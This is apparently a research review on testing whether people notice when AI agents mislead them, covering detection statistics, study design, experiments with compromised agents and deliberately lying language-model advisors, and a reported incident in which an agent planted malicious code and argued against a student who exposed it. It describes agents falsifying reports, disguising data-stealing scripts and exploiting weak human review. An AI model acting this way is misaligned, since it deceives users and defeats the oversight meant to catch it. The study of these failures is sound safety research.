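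The method suits single judgments better than long tasks. If the bookkeeper had to compare 412 invoices herself before seeing the agent's report, she would not need the agent, so a firm can use the method only on a small sample. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder, which would reduce the overreliance the test is meant to measure.

The categories "follow" and "reject" omit the most useful response to an agent, which is checking its work. Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately. This means logging whether the bookkeeper opened any invoices before she approved the report. If she approved a sound report without opening any, the table classifies this as appropriate reliance, even though she would have approved a false report the same way.

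### Counting detection

Ana might follow misleading advice because she can't tell it from sound advice, or because she rarely rejects anything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these explanations, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory assumes that each report arouses some degree of suspicion in its reader. Misleading reports arouse more on average, but some honest reports look odd and some misleading ones look fine. The reader flags a report when suspicion passes a threshold.

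The hit rate, H, is the share of misleading reports that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest reports that the reader flags. Two measures follow:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.25) is −0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell misleading reports from honest ones, and higher values mean the reader tells them apart better. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag anything, and a negative c means the reader flags readily.

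In a hypothetical set of 2,000 reports, 100 are misleading. A lenient reviewer flags 25% of the misleading reports and 5% of the honest ones, so d′ is z(0.25) − z(0.05) = −0.67 + 1.64, or about 0.97. A strict reviewer with the same d′ flags half of the misleading reports. Because z(0.5) is 0, the z-score of this reviewer's false-alarm rate must be −0.97, which means the reviewer flags about 17% of the honest reports.

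| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports flagged (of 100) | 25 | 50 |
| Honest reports flagged (of 1,900) | 95 | about 315 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 14% |
| Share of all judgments that are right | 91.5% | 82% |
| d′ | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| c | 1.16 | 0.49 |

By plain accuracy, the strict reviewer looks much worse than the lenient one, but someone who never flagged anything would beat both with 95%. Even the lenient reviewer's flags are seldom right, mainly because the base rate of misleading reports is low. If they were as common as in Yang and colleagues' sample of coding reports (37%), about 75% of the lenient reviewer's flags would be right, with no change in skill.

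We can use the same formulas to compare Ana and Ben by treating each rejected recommendation as a flag. Ana rejects 30% of the misleading advice and 10% of the sound advice, so her d′ is 0.76. Ben rejects 90% and 25%, so his is 1.96. Ben is far better at telling misleading advice from sound advice, but he loses this advantage because he is too suspicious of an agent that is right 80% of the time. If he kept his d′ and rejected only the recommendations that troubled him most, he could make the right decision about 88% of the time. Ana could barely get above 80% with any threshold. In a simulation in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards accepting the AI's advice was likewise more beneficial the more accurate the AI was compared with the person.

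### More suspicious, but no more discerning

Suppose the firm warns everyone that agents sometimes mislead, and the lenient reviewer starts to behave like the strict one. The number of misleading reports caught doubles from 25 to 50, and a manager who counts only catches will call the warning a success. But the reviewer has become more suspicious without getting better at telling misleading reports from honest ones, and now flags an additional 220 honest reports. That is about nine needless checks for each extra catch. The extra checks may be worthwhile if a misleading report does enough harm, but the firm should take them into account when it judges the warning.

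Training against fake news has often had this effect. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reanalysed the available experiments and found that, in all but two cases, the game made people readier to call news false without improving their ability to tell true from false. In one online experiment with over 14,000 people, discrimination did improve, but by less than half as much as readiness changed (0.17 against 0.40 standard deviations). This evidence is only an analogy, because judging headlines differs from judging work reports and playing a game differs from being warned by an employer. It still supports measuring both discrimination and readiness, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also recommends for AI assistance, because scores for accuracy and agreement can hide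 a shift in how much evidence people demand.

People can have a low d′ because they are inattentive or because they cannot see the relevant cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) considers whether the cues are available to a person before considering whether the person can detect them. If the agent's message is "All 412 invoices loaded and checked" and the bookkeeper has no access to the log, training will not raise her d′. A firm can test whether missing cues are the problem by giving the log to half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' d′.

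If a reviewer flags none of the honest reports, z(F) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common fix, which is to add 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of misleading reports and the number of honest reports, before calculating the rates. With this fix, d′ depends on how many reports the test includes. Someone who catches half of the misleading reports and makes no false alarms gets a d′ of about 2.25 with 40 honest reports and 3.02 with 400.

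The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among honest reports as among misleading ones, which is doubtful when some lies are blatant and others leave no trace. Researchers can test this assumption by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion from 1 to 6 instead of answering yes or no. Estimates of d′ are also imprecise when few reports are misleading. Only 100 of the 2,000 reports were misleading, so the lenient reviewer's d′ could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.25.

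### Designing the test

To measure detection, researchers need to know which reports are misleading, so they usually plant them. The hardest choice is whether to tell participants that some reports are false. An announced test measures how well people detect deception when they are looking for it, and they probably do worse on an ordinary working day. A hidden test is more realistic, but only until a participant catches the first false report and starts looking for others.

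People are also slow to report what they don't expect. Stanislaw and Todorov mention experiments in which participants seemed to need a stronger stimulus to perceive swear words than neutral ones. The participants may have seen the words but hesitated to say so because a mistake would be embarrassing. Staff who privately doubt the firm's new agent could hesitate in the same way, so a hidden test would record few flags of any kind. To check for this, researchers can tell a random half of the participants the purpose of the test. If c is lower in that half and d′ is the same, the announcement made people more suspicious but no better at detecting deception. Among participants who weren't told, a jump in false alarms after the first catch suggests that they have guessed the purpose. Researchers can also ask them at the end what they thought the study was about.

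Every test also needs honest reports, because without them a person who flags everything gets a perfect score. In the main task of Ma and colleagues' study, the agent produced the flaw by default, so the results show how many people missed it but not how many would have raised a false alarm about a sound model. The proportion of misleading reports matters too. If half the reports in a test are misleading, 83% of the lenient reviewer's flags will be right, compared with 21% in the job, where one report in 20 is misleading. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's ratings of true items when true and false items were equally common, but not when most were false. A firm that can't use a realistic mix should at least recalculate the share of right flags for the base rate it expects, and remember that people may flag less when lies are rare. The honest reports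 also have to look as odd, on average, as honest reports on the job. If they are all bland, participants can score well by flagging anything unusual, and a few items will attract nearly all the flags.

Asking "Did the agent deceive you?" first can create suspicion that wasn't there, because people then search their memories for deception. It is safer to start with "How did the work go?", then ask whether anything seemed wrong, and finally ask about false statements, without letting people change earlier answers. If a leading question has distorted the results, many people who worked with an honest agent will also say yes to it.

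Researchers should score noticing a problem separately from identifying it. A participant who complains that a compromised agent seems buggy has noticed something but hasn't identified the tampering. Counting every complaint as a detection overstates the detection rate, because the reasons people give often have nothing to do with the planted flaw. But if researchers count only full diagnoses, they leave useful suspicions out of the data.

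How often people detect a flaw depends heavily on what kind it is. Ma and colleagues also gave their participants a faulty analysis to review without AI. Seventy per cent objected to its stated plan to leave out people who did not use the tool being studied, but nobody noticed that the text described a negative relationship when the correlations were close to zero, such as −0.005. To catch this second flaw, participants had to compare a claim with its evidence, as people must when they check an agent's report. Scores from a language model also need checking. The researchers used one to help grade the main task and had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it too sometimes missed the circular label.

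Much of this research is weakened by how little participants have at stake. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. People overrely less when a mistake would hurt them, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a stranger's tweet. Participants with nothing to lose may accept everything just to finish, which looks like overreliance but is closer to boredom. Signs of this include very short decision times and missing an absurd error planted as a check. Paying a bonus for each catch with no penalty for false alarms has the opposite effect, encouraging participants to flag errors too readily, which lowers c. Rewards and penalties should roughly match the consequences of mistakes in the real job. Even the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study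 were under less pressure than usual, and one said he would not have simply handed the task to the agent if he had to present the result to leadership.

Participants can't give full consent to a deception they don't know about. They can agree to a study that withholds some information until the end, and the researcher must then tell them which reports were false and why. *Debriefing works* reports that researchers who had shown people invented news stories successfully retracted the misinformation afterwards. In a workplace study, the researcher also has to tell people whether the agent that misled them is the one they use every day, and someone has to remove the planted errors from the company's records. A follow-up question a week later can show whether participants still hold any false beliefs.

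Debriefing can bias the data in two ways. Participants may tell colleagues who haven't taken the test yet, which will raise both hits and false alarms among later participants. People who were fooled may also be more likely to withdraw their results out of embarrassment, which makes the staff look more alert than they are. The researcher should therefore report how many people withdrew and, if the terms of consent allow it, how many of them had missed the deception.

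## Testing whether people notice that an agent is misleading them

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic office work with compromised agents, then asked whether anything had seemed wrong. People who had seen only a general notice at the start noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases and correctly identified the problem in 2.7%.

### Nine jobs with compromised agents

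The participants came from Prolific and were mostly young. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, about half used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Before starting, 97% said they trusted AI at least moderately to complete tasks accurately. About three-quarters said they often checked its output, and a similar share felt confident they could spot its problems.

Each participant did three of nine jobs on a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). The three jobs took 20 to 25 minutes in total. In one job, the participant played a manager choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent to read and compare them. Participants could also open the CVs themselves. Similarly, the email job gave them a working inbox, and one of the programming jobs included complete source code. A short tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the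 task so that they wouldn't guess what the study was about.

The agent's work was flawed in all nine jobs, but the flaws varied a great deal. The medical agent summarised a depression questionnaire and reported a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The agent comparing rides added ten dollars to one company's fare, which made its rival look cheaper. The secretarial agent copied a note about recent heart surgery from a health appointment into a flight booking, and the email agent sent private details to a stranger and then deleted the traces. The letter-writing agent merely spelled "University" as "Universität", which hardly gives anyone a false belief that matters. The study therefore measures whether people notice tampering, only some of which is deception in the strict sense.

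Each participant worked with one of three warnings. An opening notice appeared once, before the work began. A constant reminder showed a small icon and a warning beside every reply. An interrupting alert stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and the participant had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

In a questionnaire for each job, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. To count as identifying the problem, a participant also had to describe correctly how the attack worked.

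### What the percentages count

| Warning | People | Cases (three per person) | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 183 | 549 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 60 | 180 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 25.0% |

The study's abstract presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of cases. 8.6% of 183 people is 15.7, which isn't a whole number of people, while 47 of the 549 cases is 8.6%, and other figures in the paper fit this reading. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three jobs, which is still poor but much better than 8.6%.

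With the interrupting alert, people identified the problem in 17.2% of cases. The paper sometimes calls this figure and the 2.7% rates of noticing, which can't be right if people noticed something in 25% and 8.6% of the same cases.

The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. The methods section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. The uneven sizes fit the data, because they give the reported overall noticing rate of 14.1%, while equal groups would give about 18%. But random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups so uneven. If the researchers added people to one group later, or assigned them in some other way, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

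If the groups were comparable, the gap between the opening notice and the interrupting alert is too large to be chance. The gap between the constant reminder and the alert, 36 cases against 45, could be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to interrupt people to work, but their noticing rates don't show that an interruption works better than a small icon.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no honest agents. People find odd things in honest AI output too. If people given only an opening notice would also have answered "yes" or "unsure" for 8.6% of untampered jobs, they showed no ability to detect tampering. The higher rates under the other warnings could mean that people grew more suspicious of everything, which is a shift in criterion rather than sensitivity. The identification figures count against this explanation. When people noticed something, they correctly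 described the attack about a third of the time under the opening notice and more than two-thirds of the time under the alert, and general suspicion is not enough to produce a correct description. But an alert that appears beside the suspicious output makes the attack easier to identify. Because there were no honest jobs, the study also can't show how people would treat an alert that was often wrong.

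The questionnaires may also have raised the noticing rates. After participants reported what they had noticed in the letter-writing job, they read that one letter had contained manipulated content and answered a question about how serious that was. Unless the researchers held such disclosures back until the end, participants answered the questions about their later jobs knowing that agents in this study could be compromised. Using only the results from each person's first job would avoid this problem.

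Those disclosures also undermine one of the paper's findings. Participants rated the tampering in the medical job as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they noticed it in only 7.3% of cases. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people know when a task is risky but fail to act on it. But participants gave the rating after learning what had happened, so it reflects how bad they thought a false depression score was in hindsight and is little evidence of what they had in mind while reading the report.

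### Where the alert helped

Only 24% of people who got the opening notice remembered seeing it, so its poor results are unsurprising. The interrupting alert was impossible to miss, but its effect varied widely between jobs.

| Job | What was wrong | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | Odd spelling of "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
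| Email | Private details sent out, traces deleted | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing a ride | One fare ten dollars too high | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much effort checking takes. Once an alert has made someone stop, a strange spelling takes seconds to find and a citation takes a click, but checking a fare or an email that no longer exists takes real work. This explanation is sensible and fits what the participants could see. The wrong spelling was on the page, whereas nothing in the ride comparison showed that the fare was false.

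No single percentage in the last column deserves much weight. Each job went to about a third of the 60 people in the alert group, so 50% means about ten people and 15% about three. The two easy jobs together differ from the two hard ones by more than chance would normally produce, but Li and colleagues chose these four jobs from nine after seeing the results.

Warnings also seem to have reassured some people who missed the tampering, by suggesting that somebody was looking after security. People who missed it often said at the end that their trust in AI had increased, and more of them said so after the reminder or the alert than after the opening notice. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Those who missed the tampering despite an alert also gave the experience the highest rating for pleasantness, 4.59 out of 5, against 3.96 for those who noticed.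 A firm that judged warnings by user satisfaction could therefore choose one that people click through.

It is strange that trust rose at all if the questionnaires had already told participants about the manipulation. Perhaps participants gave the system credit for disclosing it. They may also have skimmed the questions, since they were earning €9 an hour and had nothing at stake.

### Why people missed it

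From participants' comments, Li and colleagues derive six patterns of thinking that they believe made people vulnerable:

- task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for anything else;
- partial verification, in which they check the first few results and accept the rest;
- utility override, in which an agent is so useful that they put up with the risk;
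- transparency preference, in which they read a warning as evidence of a trustworthy system;
- algorithmic adherence, in which they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe;
- vigilance degradation, in which good experiences make them check less over time.

A student described partial verification as "I only checked the first few things if they matched". The bookkeeper with 412 invoices might be tempted to do the same. If the agent had skipped eleven invoices and she opened ten at random, she would have only about a one in four chance of finding any that it skipped.

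These patterns are useful as a list of things to look for, but they are less well supported as explanations. Li and colleagues illustrate them with quotations and don't compare how common they were among people who noticed and people who didn't. The paper also describes an "escalation effect", in which one pattern leads to another until the user gives up judging altogether. The evidence for this effect is remarks by different people, and the study did not follow any one person through the stages.

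People who were more confident of spotting AI's problems noticed at about the same rate (8.0%) as those who were less confident (8.9%), so asking staff whether they could spot a misleading agent would not identify the ones who can. The evidence on trust is mixed. People who noticed something at least once had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), but in a separate analysis the more and less trusting noticed equally often. People who had already had trouble with an AI system noticed somewhat more than those who hadn't.

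The strongest results concern what people thought during the job. Those who said the agent's output didn't match their expectations noticed something in 24% of cases, against 7% for everyone else, and the gap was about the same between people with low trust in the output and the rest. Li and colleagues treat these ratings as predictors of who will catch an attack. At least part of the causation probably runs the other way, because people gave the ratings after the job, and anyone who had spotted a wrong fare would say the output was not what they expected and they didn't trust it. The same problem affects the finding that people who relied on their own judgement noticed more (19.6% of cases, against 10.8% for those who relied mainly on something else).

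### People who know that threats are coming

The HAT-Lab participants were not told that the goal was to catch a bad agent, but players of a 2026 browser game, launched in a post titled *Continue?*, know that it is. In each 60-second round, the player supervises a coding agent and has to approve or deny its commands, some routine and some malicious.

The operator's account, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 rounds and about 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though threats made up about 34% of the commands. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of the commands that tried to access things outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords.

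The game comes closest to deception when a malicious command has an innocent name. In the most-missed example, the agent says it will run the project's "analyze" script, which normally reports on the size of a program. A log just above the approval button shows that this version would also send data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time. The game had three such disguised scripts, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. The screen showed what the disguised scripts would do, but most players, under time pressure, seem to have relied on the names.

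Here too, suspicion led players to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. scalex.dev doesn't give an overall rate of blocking safe commands, so readers can't calculate how well players told threats from safe commands. It was also debatable whether some commands were dangerous. For example, the danger of letting an agent read a programmer's settings file depends on whether the file contains passwords, which players could not know. People may also have played many rounds each, so the 40,000 rounds may come from fewer than 40,000 people.

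Real work has far fewer threats than the game, and nobody announces them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to those conditions, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs commands. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time.

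Testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of all requests to run commands, most of which are presumably harmless. The two figures come from different people, but they suggest that a tester late in a session was hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a typical user is to stop any command. Users reject far more of the plans the agent proposes, 39%. They may still read plans because these are written in ordinary language and come up less often. Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people stop few dangerous commands, but the design is simple and the sample large.

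The testers did far worse than the players, who were looking for threats. Expecting threats can't explain the whole gap, though, because the commands, the people and the share of threats also differed.

### Honesty as the default assumption

Communication researchers would have expected people to do badly in an unannounced test. *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) introduced a general account of human deception, in which people normally take what others tell them as honest without considering whether it is. This habit saves a great deal of effort and is usually right, because most communication is honest, but it also leads people to believe an occasional lie.

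People abandon the assumption of honesty only when something triggers suspicion. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a strong enough trigger leads the person to examine the message more closely, and they conclude that it is a lie if the evidence passes a further threshold. Otherwise, they go back to believing it.

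People are barely better than chance at judging whether someone is lying, even when researchers explicitly ask them to. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises the standard review, in which Bond and DePaulo combined more than 200 studies. People without special training judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2. A more recent experiment, *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people were 50 to 53% accurate and judged 59 to 64% of messages honest.

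Making people warier doesn't clearly help them detect lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites replications in which people who trust others more also believe more of what they hear, but are no better or worse at telling lies from truths. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend their finding that distrust makes people less accurate at judging both lies and truths, partly because they rely on mistaken ideas of how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubts this because the signs people look for are mostly useless rather than reliably wrong, so relying on them should leave accuracy near chance.

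The theory probably applies fairly well to agents. Levine describes it as a theory of communication between humans, but extends it to AI in *Automated Trust* (2026), arguing that people don't consider whether information is true unless something triggers them to. The HAT-Lab results fit this. People rarely noticed anything after a notice that most of them had overlooked, and noticed more when a warning reached them at the right moment.

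They fit other explanations equally well. Another account, the adaptive lie detector, holds that people use whatever evidence they have and, when they have little, guess from how often others are honest. Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. With agents, the predictions might differ. Suppose the bookkeeper learns that more than a third of coding agents' work reports contain an unsupported claim, as Yang and colleagues found, and nothing about tonight's message looks odd. If she guesses from past frequencies, she should now doubt the message, but if she believes by default, she may go on accepting such messages until one contradicts something she knows. No experiment with agents seems to have tested this.

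Li and colleagues also suggest that people may miss an agent's deception because, after delegating a task, they mainly ask whether it is done. Someone who gets an unexpected email, by contrast, may ask whether it is safe. People may also have fewer reasons to suspect an agent. They become suspicious of a person who stands to gain from a lie, but most of the ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed thought that ChatGPT could not deceive on purpose.

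The 54% figure carries over much less well. In most of the research behind it, people judged speakers by how they behaved, and a written work report has no face or voice to study. But the agent may leave a log, files and a list of commands, which can show that a claim is false. Levine himself expects careful thought to improve accuracy when the content of a message gives useful evidence. Checking an agent's report is closer to fact-checking, which *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* treats as overlapping with lie detection but separate from it. This helps the bookkeeper, who can find out that eleven invoices are missing without first deciding whether the agent meant to mislead her.

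The gap between the 47% of human lies that people catch and the 8.6% in HAT-Lab also doesn't show that agents are far better liars. Participants in lie-detection studies know they are judging honesty and have to give an answer every time, while HAT-Lab's participants were trying to book a ride.

### Whether expertise protects

In HAT-Lab, technical professionals were less likely than other participants to notice the deception under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent works as it should.

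The paradox may not exist, because across the three groups professionals noticed something in about 12% of cases and others in about 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also barely measures expertise in the task, since the professionals were IT workers and seven of the nine jobs were things like choosing a ride or summarising a medical questionnaire. The professionals did do worse in the two programming jobs (0% against 8.1% when choosing a software library, and 9.1% against 13.5% when assessing code), but only about a third of the participants did each of these jobs, so the percentages represent a handful of people. The researchers also favoured people with relevant backgrounds when assigning the programming jobs, so some of the "general users" who did them were probably experienced programmers.

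There is firmer evidence that people with a master's degree or doctorate were less likely to notice they were being misled than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%). But participants did different sets of jobs, partly according to their background, and some jobs were harder, so the safest conclusion is that technical skill and education gave no visible protection.

That agrees with the research on human liars. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work should have given them practice at detecting lies were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for novices. People don't learn much from being lied to if nobody tells them afterwards which statements were lies.

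There is little evidence on whether expertise in the subject of the work helps people notice that an agent is misleading them. In Ma and colleagues' study, everyone who noticed or avoided the agent's invented label was an expert, but some experts missed it. Knowing what a sound analysis looks like may have been necessary in that study, but it wasn't enough. Nobody has shown whether a psychiatrist would be more likely than a programmer to notice HAT-Lab's false depression score, and Li and colleagues leave the question open.

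In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, a student exposed the agent's malicious code. Reuters' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* reports that Sinan Can Demir found the code while looking for projects to add to his CV and posted a warning. The agent then used two accounts to argue in detail that he was wrong. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir began to doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. He had assumed he was arguing with a person, and told Reuters, "I didn't think that an AI could be capable of lying to real developers."

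## Tracking whether people stop relying on a misleading agent

Someone who misses one misleading report may still catch on after several. The bookkeeper works with the same agent every quarter, so her firm needs to know whether she would still accept "all 412 checked" after the agent had been wrong four or five times. To study this, researchers have people work repeatedly with one agent, control how often it is right, and record whether people follow it less as it makes more errors. They also control whether people get ground-truth feedback, which is being told the right answer after each decision.

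### An advisor that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people stop relying on a misleading advisor. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. In an earlier trial run, people got only 47% of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped. They could change their answers.

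The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

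In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the right answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. On it, 95% switched to the advisor's answer if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Four errors in a row clearly reduced the advisor's influence, but most participants still switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would switch by chance. Over the final conversation, participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

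In Experiment 2, 128 students followed the same procedure but received no feedback. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an advisor that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Because those two experiments took place at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It dropped the half-right advisor and made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups had conversations, while the others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer.

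| Advice | Feedback | Misled by an advisor that had always been right | Misled by an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but feedback also helped people tell good hints from bad ones, so people were probably learning from the model's track record rather than from any rapport with it.

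Feedback cut the influence of the advisor that had always been wrong from 48% to 21%, and raised that of the advisor that had always been right from 38% to 67%. Everyone in that 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the figure doesn't show healthy trust in a helpful model. The average of the two rates barely moved, from 43% to 44%. Feedback taught people which advisor had a good record, but this made them more vulnerable when that advisor misled them. An older study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), also found that feedback on outcomes made people follow an AI's predictions more closely, and that it had a larger effect than showing them how the AI worked.

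Jones and colleagues report that the 21% was not significantly above the 3% they would expect by chance. But it is seven times as high, and each group had only 39 to 61 people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people had stopped listening.

### Doubting the claim but not the advisor

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the advisor disagreed with people who got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet on the fifth question, they followed the advisor that had always been wrong about as readily as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, the bookkeeper might correct an odd total and then accept the rest of the agent's report.

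Here too, ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. In Experiment 1, students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still followed it. Students in Experiment 2 got no feedback, but they still said the always-wrong advisor had made false statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). This did not affect whose advice they took.

Participants also could not tell why the advisor was wrong. In Experiment 1, those whose advisor had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the model had been instructed to mislead them. Someone who mistakes deception for incompetence may give the agent easier tasks rather than stop relying on it.

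### Human advisors

Experiment 4 compared the language model with human advisors. It included 386 American adults from Prolific, of whom 263 made decisions and 123 played the advisor. The advisors were right either every time or half the time in the first four conversations, and everyone who made decisions got feedback.

Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations where the advisor supported the participant's existing view. On the final question, where the advisor always disagreed with the participant, the rates work out to about 71% and 48%.

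| Advisor | Followed after a perfect record | Followed after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

The track record made a large difference for the model but no clear difference for human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, or that the human advisors explained their answers so poorly that participants gave them little credit for being right. The second reason seems likely, because the researchers had told these advisors which answer to defend, and in 48% of conversations it contradicted the advisor's own earlier answer. Their messages were also only about a quarter as long as the model's. The experiment therefore shows that a language model is more persuasive than a stranger defending a randomly assigned position, but it gives little evidence about how the model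 would compare with an experienced colleague.

Participants sided with the model 83% of the time when it first disagreed with them, before it had any track record. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, and much of the difference could be chance. If trust starts this high at work, a new agent will influence people before there is evidence that it is reliable, and only evidence of failure will reduce that influence.

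### How much the truth helps

Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a weak advantage over false ones in conversation. Across the pooled conversations in which the advisor's track record could not explain the result, models persuaded people 81% of the time with true claims and 71% of the time with false ones. The researchers had expected conversation to expose false claims, which might have made feedback unnecessary.

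The truth's advantage depended on how confident people were at the start, ranging from about one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident to 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. With hints, the truth had no advantage. On the last question in Experiment 4, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. The model succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, so it did almost as well with false claims as human advisors did with true ones.

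Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more answers right but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion somewhat better.

The puzzles were short and carried no reward for correct answers, and the average conversation in Experiment 1 lasted little more than a minute. The first three experiments used students at one American university. Since everyone in Experiment 4 got feedback, the finding that people fail to adjust without it comes only from those students. The consent form told participants to expect some deception, and the instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong, which should have made them warier than an employee using an approved tool. The model also abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in Experiment 3, so a more consistent model might have misled more people. Few firms would keep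 an agent that was wrong every time, so a more realistic danger is an agent that is usually right but sometimes misleading.

### An AI teammate that turns after ten rounds

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied a misleading agent. In their laboratory, 75 university students worked in teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI. In each round, the players answered a question separately, saw the AI's answer, discussed the options and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. They then learned the right answer and their score.

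The team's score was the total number of points it had given to members who were right. Suppose each player has 100 points, and all three give 40 to the AI and 20 to each human, including themselves. If the AI and one human are right, the team scores 180 out of 300. If only that human is right, it scores 60. The points directly measure reliance, because a team that backs a misleading AI immediately scores lower.

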